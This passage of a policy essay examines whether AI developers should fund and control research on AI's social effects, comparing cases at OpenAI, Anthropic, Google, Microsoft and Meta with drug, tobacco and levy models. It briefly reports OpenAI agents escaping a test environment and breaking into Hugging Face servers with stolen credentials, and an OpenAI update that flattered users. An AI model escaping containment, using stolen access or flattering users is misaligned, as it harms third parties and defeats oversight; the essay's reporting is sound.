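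The study did not stop OpenAI from releasing an update in April 2025 that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns before the release. The company overruled them because tests showed that users kept coming back, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a summary of the *Times* investigation.

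OpenAI made larger changes later that year. It added reminders to take breaks during long sessions and made emotional reliance one of its standard safety tests, alongside suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company's 3 October update drew on work with more than 170 mental health experts, and that it reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80 per cent.

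In the new test, an AI model grades whether replies break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI reports that the August version of GPT-5 failed about 49 per cent of the time and the October version about 2 per cent (scores of 0.507 and 0.976), but warns that these rates do not represent ordinary conversations. The company wrote the rules, chose the test cases and ran the grading.

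Of the four steps from a study to a benefit, only the first, publication, is certain. Uptake is likely, because the new test covers the problem the study examined. It is much harder to show that the study changed the decision. Between March and October, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and newspapers reported on users who had developed delusions while talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI would probably have acted without the study, though the study may have helped its staff decide what to measure.

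Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether users are better off. The test scores ChatGPT's replies, whereas participants in the MIT trial reported how lonely they felt. Repeating that trial with the updated model would give better evidence.

In November 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT more personality. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) contrasted this change with the March findings. But the trial had found that an engaging voice did no more harm than a neutral one, so the decision didn't clearly contradict the research.

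### A principle from the public

One study changed how Anthropic trained Claude. In 2023 Anthropic's societal impacts team and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. They proposed 1,127 statements and voted on them, and the researchers turned the popular ones into a list of principles. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said this research had led it to add a principle encouraging respect for disability rights.

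Anthropic credited the study with the change, so this case is stronger than OpenAI's on the second and third steps. But Anthropic is the only source for that claim, and it took one principle from a long list, using the full list only to train an experimental model. The study is also an unusual kind of societal-consequences research, since it was about what people want from AI rather than how AI affects them.

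The same team helped build Clio, the privacy-preserving tool behind the Economic Index. Anthropic says it used Clio to find a network of accounts that were using Claude to write spam for search engines, and that it removed them. This work was useful, but it enforced a rule the company already had.

Decisions that came from Anthropic's research on jobs are harder to find. Anthropic gave no example when it announced its institute, although its economists and societal impacts team had been publishing for some time.

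### Unwelcome findings at Google, Microsoft and Meta

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote a paper with colleagues inside and outside the company about the risks of ever larger language models. It covered their energy use, the prejudices they learn from web text, and readers' tendency to find meaning in fluent sentences. Google was already using such models in its search engine. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says it fired her.

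Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said she had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, although the review needed two weeks. He also said it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. These may have been fair criticisms, but the conference had its own reviewers to judge the paper, and they accepted it.

The dispute went beyond one paper. That December, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led the team and co-written the paper, for moving confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

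Microsoft's ethics and society team, whose researchers worked on products rather than papers, had about 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, and Microsoft laid off the remaining members in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The newsletter Platformer reported that an executive had told the team that top executives were pressing to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly.

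Before the cuts, the team had warned in a memo that Microsoft's new image generator could harm artists by imitating their styles, and had suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking them. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch in response to the memo. It also said it had increased its spending on responsible AI, and it kept a separate office that sets the rules for its products. The memo clearly reached the people in charge, but what they did about it remains disputed.

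The Anthropic Institute began with about as many people as Microsoft's team had at its peak. Its head, Jack Clark, has said he has "no concerns" about research funding, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. His confidence may not mean the funding will last, since Microsoft's team might also have had no concerns in 2020.

Meta provides the best view of what happens to internal research, because outsiders have obtained some of it. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published slides that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. One slide, from 2019, read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The company, then called Facebook, replied that the newspaper had misrepresented small studies intended to improve the product. It said that on 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety but not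 body image, teenage girls who were struggling more often said Instagram helped than that it made things worse.

Thirteen days after the article, Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. The company had known about the body image finding for about two years and had continued with the plan. The publicity, and the politicians and parents who responded to it, therefore did more to bring about the pause than the research itself, though there could have been no leak without the research.

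Another Meta study became public only through a lawsuit by American school districts. In 2020 Meta and the survey company Nielsen found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project. A spokesman said the study's method was flawed, and staff had argued internally that press coverage had influenced how participants felt.

That is a reasonable worry about any study in which people know they have given something up. However, economists led by Hunt Allcott had also found a small improvement in well-being in a similar experiment before the 2018 American elections, when they paid people to stay off Facebook for four weeks. They didn't need Facebook's help, but testing whether a particular ChatGPT setting makes people lonelier would be much harder without OpenAI's.

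### OpenAI's economists

The disputes at OpenAI concern the kind of research that AI developers now fund with large grants. Tom Cunningham, an economist at the company, left in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which drew on WIRED's reporting. Four people also told WIRED that OpenAI had become more guarded about releasing studies of AI's economic harms, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. At least one other member of Cunningham's team had left.

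OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and expanded its research to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems.

OpenAI hired a chief economist in 2024, a year before Cunningham left, so the hire is a weak answer to him. Kwon's position is sensible for a company, but it leaves open what happens to a study that identifies a problem without offering a solution.

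A year earlier, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had made a similar complaint about research on the risks of very advanced AI. He told Fortune (2024) that people trying to publish such research faced a "chilling effect" and that the company's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Two people describing the same pressure on separate kinds of research are more convincing than one, though former employees can have grievances.

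But OpenAI was still publishing. In the month Cunningham left, it released a large study of how people use ChatGPT, and he was one of its seven authors. Zoë Hitzig, another author, resigned in February 2026. She had "deep reservations" about OpenAI's plan for advertising in ChatGPT and its potential for manipulating users, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI has said that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig now works for Anthropic, a competitor.

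In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had studied how prepared the world was for very capable AI, and moved its economic research group to another department, as Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. According to The Next Web, this was one of three teams working on the long-term effects of AI that OpenAI closed between May 2024 and February 2026. Companies often reorganise, and much of the work may have continued under other names. But a researcher halfway through a two-year study has reason to worry if her team might be closed before she finishes.

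### What METR could see but not publish

In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, got much closer to a developer's records than most outside researchers do. It was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, which is closer to technical safety than to societal consequences, but the terms of its access are a useful guide to the best an outside economist could hope for.

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal benchmark scores, computing figures and forecasts for a future model. They took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October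 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration.

Readers can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether the findings depended on the removed information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

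The House of Commons business committee asked for the full version in November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, giving the same reason and adding that the material was commercially very sensitive. She accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chairman, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

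Anthropic's reason is serious. If faster AI development is dangerous, a public account of how one company achieved it could make the danger worse. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted. The reason is also a weaker argument for refusing Byrne's second request, since a committee can read a document without publishing it. Committees do leak, though, and Anthropic may decide that the risk is too great.

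Earlier reviews had gone more smoothly. In October 2025 METR (2025) judged Anthropic's cuts to a report on the risk of sabotage by its models "justified on balance". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had no important redactions beyond those it disclosed. Anthropic has not necessarily become more secretive, because METR saw much more in the autumn and there was more to remove.

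Despite the cuts, the access revealed information the public would not otherwise have learned. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early-warning threshold in the company's safety policy.

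Five days later, in an amended share filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that METR's work had some influence, but Anthropic had the same data and may have been about to reach that conclusion anyway.

Anthropic also gave METR more access after METR criticized one of its risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey about the use of Anthropic's models. However, Anthropic still decides who gets access. In September it declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

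### Three dismissals at OpenAI

METR was also working with OpenAI. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

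OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details.

The three gave different accounts of their firing, which Forlini (2026) collected in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak, METR's technical contact for the investigation, said a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni said OpenAI fired them for putting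 safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

In a joint letter, the fired OpenAI employees denied leaking to the press and said they feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to restrict outside auditors. OpenAI denies that it has abandoned its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence whether misconduct was the real reason for the three dismissals. An employer has good reasons not to publish the details of a misconduct case, but withholding them would also hide a pretext. The dismissals provide little direct evidence about research on societal consequences, since none of the three people was studying jobs, institutions or relationships. They also didn't keep METR's report from the public, because it was already out.

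The two accounts matter here because of Korbak's job. Outside researchers who want to use a company's records need someone inside who can explain what exists and argue for its release. OpenAI's account implies that this person should follow the rules on information closely, while Korbak's implies that the rules can change after the event. An employee who can't tell which is true will probably share less, which would affect an economist studying layoffs as much as an auditor studying a break-in.

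### Why the record looks the way it does

The table shows where the main cases fall on the first three steps of the chain. It omits the fourth, the effect on people's lives, because no one has demonstrated one.

| Research | Published? | Did decision-makers use it? | What changed | Who is the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and MIT on emotional reliance | Yes | Probably | A new test and a model update, with other strong causes | OpenAI only |
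| Anthropic's survey on rules for AI | Yes | Yes | One training principle | Anthropic only |
| Google paper on large language models | Yes, against managers' wishes | They read it and objected | No known change to products | Google and the researchers |
| Microsoft memo on artists | No, reporters obtained it | They received it | Disputed | Microsoft and employees |
| Meta slides on teenage girls | No, an employee leaked them | Not visibly before the leak | A pause on Instagram for children, after the leak | Leaked slides and Meta |
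| Meta experiment on leaving Facebook | No, it emerged in a lawsuit | Yes | Meta ended the research | Court filing and Meta |
| METR on the speed of Anthropic's research | In part | Probably | Anthropic declared a threshold met | METR and Anthropic |

The confirmed changes cost the companies little, and no company in these cases cancelled a product or gave up revenue because of its own research alone. This could mean that such research has little influence when money is at stake, or that the strongest examples are not public, because a company has no reason to advertise that it nearly released something harmful.

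Suppose two companies each run 40 studies. The first acts on 30 and buries 2. It publicizes 5 of the 30, and an employee leaks one of the 2 it buried. The second acts on 5, publicizes all of them, and buries 30, but only one of those leaks because its staff are afraid. Outsiders would see five successes and one suppressed study at each company, though the first acted on six times as many studies as the second.

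A company's reputation is therefore a poor guide to how it treats research. Anthropic has no publicly known case like Gebru's. That may reflect better behaviour, but the company is also much younger than Google or Meta, and its institute is only nine months old. To tell the two imaginary companies apart, outsiders would need a list of every study each had started, including unpublished ones. No AI developer is known to publish such a list.

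## Should the developers be the ones to pay?

A company that funds research on its own AI usually also chooses the projects and decides who may see its data. A law or a contract could separate these three roles, though people tend to defend or attack the arrangement as a whole. Developers probably should pay, because they profit from the technology and can afford to. The case for letting them choose the research is much weaker. Their control over data may matter most, since academics who refused a company's money have still ended up working on its terms.

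### The case for company money

The moral argument is that anyone who profits from a risky activity should bear the costs it imposes on others, including the cost of finding out how large they are. This resembles the "polluter pays" principle, which the OECD's member governments adopted for environmental policy in 1972.

The neural-network pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton made the boldest proposal of this kind for AI, with more than 20 colleagues, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. If half of Anthropic's computing bill goes to research, its share would be

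$25.1 billion × 1/2 × 1/3 ≈ $4.2 billion a year.

That is about 40 times what Anthropic's research fund would spend each year if the money lasted two years. But Bengio and his colleagues mostly list technical problems, such as supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check, and set no figure for research on societal consequences. They also let whoever controls the budget choose the projects, so a company could meet the target entirely with studies it picked itself.

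Another argument for having developers pay is that only they hold the data. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor who observed a large study of Facebook's effects on voters, told Hendrix (2023, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*) that the outside academics could not have written their papers without the company's cooperation. Even some of the strongest critics of company influence agree that collaboration can give academics data they would not otherwise get.

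The argument is stronger for some questions than others. Fairlie and Wu needed only a government survey to look for job losses among graduates, but studying how a new ChatGPT setting affects millions of users requires OpenAI's help. Either way, the argument is a reason for companies to open their records, which they could do without funding or choosing the research.

Companies can also move faster than public funders. OpenAI asked for policy ideas in April 2026 and announced 14 grants in August. The genome programme's studies of cystic fibrosis testing did not influence expert recommendations until six years after the programme invited proposals. Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, hoped the winning organisations would become "laboratories of democracy", Chalfant reported.

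Ten American foundations have promised $500 million, two and a half times the size of Anthropic's fund, through a coalition called Humanity AI. The claim that nobody else has pledged as much is therefore out of date, though much of the coalition's money will pay for things other than research.

### The case against it

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case against company influence in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. They describe how a company can influence research without bribery or fraud, through a process they call industrial selection. The company finds researchers whose honest methods already tend to produce results it likes, funds them and leaves them alone.

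Suppose 20 economists study AI and jobs, and each writes one paper a year. Ten use methods that usually find small job losses, and ten use methods that usually find large ones. A company funds eight of the economists who tend to find small losses and two of the others, and each grant doubles a researcher's output. The economists who usually find small losses would then write 18 papers a year, and the others would write 12. A legislator who counted papers would see an even split become 60 to 40, although no economist had changed her mind or altered a result.

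A funder can also draw attention to causes of a problem other than its own products. Coca-Cola paid for research on how lack of exercise contributes to obesity, a real question but not the one that threatens its sales. Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's group thinks social media companies did something similar by supporting studies of why people share false stories rather than studies of how the platforms' design spreads them.

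Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argued in 2020 that technology companies' relations with universities resembled the tobacco industry's. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites their finding that the large majority of computer science academics had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken money from them. Experts with no such ties are therefore hard to find, and a scholar who hopes for another grant has a reason to avoid criticizing the funder. But computer scientists often take industry jobs for reasons unrelated to society's view of AI, and the figure does not show that the money changed anyone's opinion.

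Funding research can also win developers goodwill and delay regulation. The academics' main example is Social Science One, a data-sharing programme that Facebook supported after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users. Researchers waited almost two years for the data, and several papers had come out before anyone discovered that a large group of users was missing from it. The academics found no sign that Facebook had intended either problem, but the company got credit for openness when it announced the programme, long before researchers could use the data.

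The remaining worry is that public bodies will leave this research to companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn against relying on an industry as the only source of research on its own effects. So far there is little sign that company money has displaced public money. Congress closed the OTA decades before AI developers offered grants, and the House committee that voted to halve GAO's budget had other disputes with the agency. Company programmes might still make the next cut easier to defend.

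### How sponsors affect drug trials

The best evidence that funders affect research results comes from medicine, where researchers have run thousands of similar trials for different sponsors. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers in its 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. Each paper compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies that had other funding. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

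Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the sponsor's product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 per cent of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 per cent of sponsored studies would. If 50 per cent of independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 per cent of sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. They had only four papers on side effects, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

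Part of the gap could be innocent, because companies tend to pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising. But sponsors can also compare their drug with a weak rival, or leave disappointing trials unpublished. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for why conclusions matched the data less often in sponsored studies than in independent ones.

The reviewers could not find the cause of the difference with the usual checks, so a journal editor who relied on those checks would miss it too. Sponsored trials were no worse at allocating patients fairly or keeping track of them, and they were better at hiding from participants or staff who was getting which treatment (blinding).

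Sharing the cost with another funder may help a little. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry money. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of those funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. The mixed group may have been testing less certain treatments, so funding may not explain the whole difference. Trials whose full protocols were available favoured the sponsor about as often as the others.

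### The tobacco industry's research council

American cigarette companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in January 1954, weeks after reports that tobacco tar caused tumours in mice. They announced it in advertisements in more than 400 newspapers and promised to help pay for research into tobacco and health. The committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research, gave roughly $300 million to more than a thousand scientists over four decades.

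A board of outside scientists chose most of the grants at the tobacco companies' research council, and many of the studies were good. But a lot of the money went to general research on how cancer develops, at a time when the evidence that smoking caused it was already strong. The companies' lawyers picked some "special projects", and the companies cited the council's work as proof that the question was still open. Their 1998 settlement with the American states required them to dissolve the council. In 2006 a federal judge found that they had defrauded the public for decades and had used the council to do it.

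This history suggests that independent reviewers are not enough to make company funding safe. The reviewers could pick good scientists, but they could not stop the sponsors from using a research programme to delay a conclusion. AI developers have behaved differently in at least one respect. The cigarette companies denied for decades that their product killed people, whereas Anthropic's chief executive has publicly predicted mass job losses from products like his own.

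### Independence by permission

In 2020 Facebook (now Meta) invited outside academics to study how its platforms affected Americans during that year's election. Its announced terms (Facebook, 2020) were better than those AI developers usually offer now. The researchers would register their plans in advance and publish in open-access journals, and the company intended to release anonymised data so that others could check the results. Wagner would observe the process and comment on it publicly.

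Meta paid for the studies, but the academics took no money from the company. They had their own press team, which they kept from meeting with Meta's, and made the final decisions about methods and the text of the papers. Wagner watched about 350 online meetings and interviewed 41 people. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but told Hendrix that the project should not be a model for others.

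He had several reasons. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it did not let the academics invent new features to test. The academics could see the code and watch analyses on the screens of Meta's researchers, but they never held the raw data. To get it, they would have had to become temporary employees, which they had declined to do in order to stay independent.

The outside researchers also had to know what to ask for. Meta refused one team's request for data on who follows whom. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data after all, since another team on the project had some. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

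The order of the papers also mattered. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner said Meta's researchers expected the experiments that changed users' feeds to show small effects, and pushed to finish them first. When the first four of about 17 papers appeared in 2023, many headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for political polarisation. The feed experiments were also the quickest to analyse, so Meta may have had no hidden motive. But Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, then made claims about the results that Wagner and the journal *Science* both thought went too far.

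A bigger problem emerged after publication, when Bak-Coleman and colleagues reported that Meta had taken 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study without telling readers of the papers. These measures reduced such content, so the academics may have tested a version of Facebook with less of it than usual. Registering a study in advance could not prevent this, because it commits only the researchers to a plan and the company can still change its product.

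The same critics point out that a verdict can depend heavily on a statistical convention. People who left the platform cast 2.6 per cent fewer votes for Donald Trump. That result passed the usual 5 per cent test of significance on its own, but not after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had examined. Meta's earlier research on its benefits to well-being had used a looser 10 per cent test, which even the adjusted result would have passed. This shows why the same standard should apply to good and bad news about a product. It does not show that Meta bent the study, because the adjustment is good practice and the academics had the final say on methods.

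Wagner wrote that "independence by permission is not independent at all", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*. This is a fair judgement of the arrangement, because outsiders could rely on the results only if Meta had chosen to cooperate fully, though it may be too harsh on a project that produced research he trusted.

### How far this carries over to AI

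Social media is a closer comparison than drugs or cigarettes, since technology companies also control the data there. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, searching public records for recent ties between the papers' authors and Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found that 49 per cent of the papers had a tie that the journal's rules covered, but readers could find one in only 20 per cent. Of the 227 papers whose authors had declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had such a tie.

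These figures could be too high, because the researchers counted past collaboration with a company's employees as well as money, and they counted a tie to any of the four companies, even if the paper was about another one. The figures could also be too low, because in public sources the researchers found only 14 per cent of the years in which journal editors had company funding. The rest appeared only on the editors' CVs.

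The evidence that company ties affect the choice of research topics is mixed. Papers with such ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms work, as the theory of distraction predicts. But they were about as common as expected in research on mental health, a subject on which Meta faced some of its worst publicity. The researchers did not test whether papers with ties reached conclusions more favorable to the companies.

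There is less evidence about AI specifically. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that such papers are cited more often and are more insular, but it measures citations rather than conclusions. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* criticises a well-known article on AI policy because five of its 17 authors had not disclosed their ties to companies that future rules could affect. This doesn't show whether the article would have been different without those five. Nobody appears to have compared a large set of company-funded studies of AI's effects on jobs or well-being with independent ones, as Cochrane did for drug studies.

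Such a comparison would be harder to interpret because, while a drug company wants its drug to work, it is not obvious what an AI developer wants a study of jobs to find. If the study predicts large job losses, customers may see the product as powerful, but legislators may decide to tax it. If it predicts small losses, legislators may relax, but investors may worry. A developer could therefore accept a wide range of results.

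The bias is more likely to affect which remedies get attention. Most of the ideas Anthropic suggests for field trials, such as guaranteed incomes, public jobs and better retraining, are policies that governments would adopt after AI had spread. Studies of whether a company should delay a release or give up a profitable feature would threaten Anthropic more. Anthropic and OpenAI do list some questions that are awkward for them, and it would be a good sign if they funded researchers who are likely to reach unwelcome conclusions.

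OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange, with its company review and optional publication, also gives researchers less control than Meta did in 2020. The academics who worked with Meta had committed to publish before anyone knew the results, and this still did not satisfy the project's observer.

### Making every developer pay

Under a levy, all developers above a certain size would still pay for the research, but a public body would choose which studies to fund. These developers could no longer benefit from a rival's funding while paying nothing themselves. They also could not withdraw their money after an embarrassing result.

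Britain requires gambling companies to fund research on gambling. For years the companies made voluntary donations towards research and treatment, and critics complained about the industry's influence over the work. In April 2025 the government replaced the donations with a compulsory levy, a fifth of which goes to research through the national research funder. It is too early to say whether the research has changed.

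The closest thing to a research levy that AI developers face may be the annual supervisory fee that very large online services pay the European Commission under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. As Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*, these services must pay the fee each year. It covers enforcement of the law and does not fund research grants. The Act also caps the fee at 0.05 per cent of a company's worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. This cap makes the fee a poor model for AI, where developers can spend billions on computing and still lose money.

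A levy on computing would avoid this problem. At a rate of 0.4 per cent, Anthropic would owe about $100 million for 2026, half the total of its voluntary fund. Like a set-aside, the levy would grow with the company's spending, and the company would have to pay it every year, whether or not it liked the research.

The drawbacks of a levy are mostly political. A legislature has to pass it, and a later one can divert the money. The public body would need protection from ministers as well as from companies. Lori Andrews resigned from the genome programme's Working Group, which involved no company money, because she thought a government agency was interfering in it.

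### A legal right to company data

Researchers have learned not to depend on voluntary access, because a company can end it when research becomes inconvenient. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, recounts that X, formerly Twitter, ended free data access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular research tool, the following year.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to platform data that they previously needed a company's permission to use. It covers services that at least 45 million people in the EU use each month. The European Commission (2025) describes two routes to the data. Paragraph 12 lets researchers collect data that is already public on a service. Paragraph 4 lets researchers approved by a national regulator apply for data that is not public, such as records of which posts users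 saw. Ohme and Seiling (2026), in *Finally, Access*, call Article 40 the first legal right of independent researchers to platform data in the public interest.

The second route has started very slowly. Applications opened in late October 2025, and regulators had received 49 by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said then that no researcher had yet obtained access, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. In mid-September, Katrin Weller, a researcher at the German social science institute GESIS, told a conference that regulators still had not approved any requests, according to Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

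*If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes how two computer scientists and a lawyer applied for TikTok data on the day the system opened. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election, which the Commission was already investigating. After about 80 working days, the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven conditions. One was proof that they worked at universities, which they failed because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages.

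Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had written something like a grant proposal, but the regulator needed a legal file that could survive a challenge in court. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers and its data protection and security staff from the start. They also think such sensitive data deserves strict safeguards. That seems reasonable, but the right to request data will not help many scholars if only well-staffed universities can use it.

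The route to public data works better on some services than on others. Self-reported results suggest that X rejected about three quarters of applications while TikTok approved about three quarters, according to Bruns's Snurblog post on Weller's talk. The Commission has fined X under the Act, so researchers have a powerful enforcer behind them, even if it acts slowly.

The law now applies to ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the Commission classified it as a very large search engine, the first chatbot to get that status, and gave OpenAI four months to comply (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). No other chatbot had received that status by mid-October. Under this classification, researchers may be able to request ChatGPT records from early 2027 that OpenAI would never offer through its Exchange. They could study emotional reliance, for example,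 because the law names mental well-being among the risks it covers.

Jobs are a harder case. The listed risks include threats to elections, public health, children and fundamental rights, but not unemployment or low pay. An economist studying whether ChatGPT was keeping graduates from getting their first jobs would have to present this as a threat to a fundamental right, and the regulator might disagree. Even if it agreed, she would get OpenAI's records but not those of the firms that had stopped hiring.

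### Public grants and foundations

Neither a levy nor Article 40 covers most AI research, so taxpayers and donors are left to fund it. Public grants have the best record of letting scholars choose their own questions, as the genome programme showed. But public funders can have their own interests, particularly when the same agency promotes the technology. Dolan and colleagues ask whether money set aside from the genome institute's own budget can produce policy in the public interest. A grant from an agency that does not build AI would avoid that problem, though it would not give the researcher any company data.

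Foundations can move faster than governments and have no AI products to defend. Humanity AI is a five-year coalition of ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Omidyar Network. Cummings (2026), in *Humanity AI's $500M Coalition Just Made Its First $18M Bet*, lists nine grants of $500,000 each, announced in May 2026. One went to the institute that Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google, so at least one prominent critic of the industry now has funding from outside it. Another went to the AI Now Institute, which studies how to hold AI companies accountable. The coalition will also spend $3 million on public discussions of AI in libraries, and it planned a $10 million open call for the summer.

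The named grants come to $7.5 million, and several of the recipients mainly do policy work, journalism or advocacy. The coalition focuses on democracy, workers, journalism and education because foundations, like companies, choose questions that reflect their own priorities. They can also lose interest. One member, Mozilla, has long depended on a search deal with Google for most of its income. This is a much weaker conflict than OpenAI's in studying ChatGPT, but it shows how hard it is to find money with no connection to the industry.

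The table compares the options by who would pay, who would choose and who would control access to the data.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the research | Who decides on access to company data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own grants | The developer | The developer, from scholars' proposals | The developer |
| Meta's 2020 election studies | Meta, though the academics took no pay | The academics, within Meta's limits | Meta |
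| A levy | Every large developer | A public body | The developer, unless the law says otherwise |
| Article 40 | Whoever funds the researcher | The researcher, within a list of risks | A regulator |
| Public grants | Taxpayers | The agency and its expert reviewers | The developer |
| Humanity AI | Ten foundations | The foundations | The developer |

No option in the table solves all three problems by itself. A levy combined with a right like Article 40 would come closest, because developers would pay without choosing the research or deciding who sees the data. Until legislators enact that combination, a company could give money to an outside body that chooses the grants. Car makers have done something similar through the Health Effects Institute, which they fund jointly with the US government to study air pollution.

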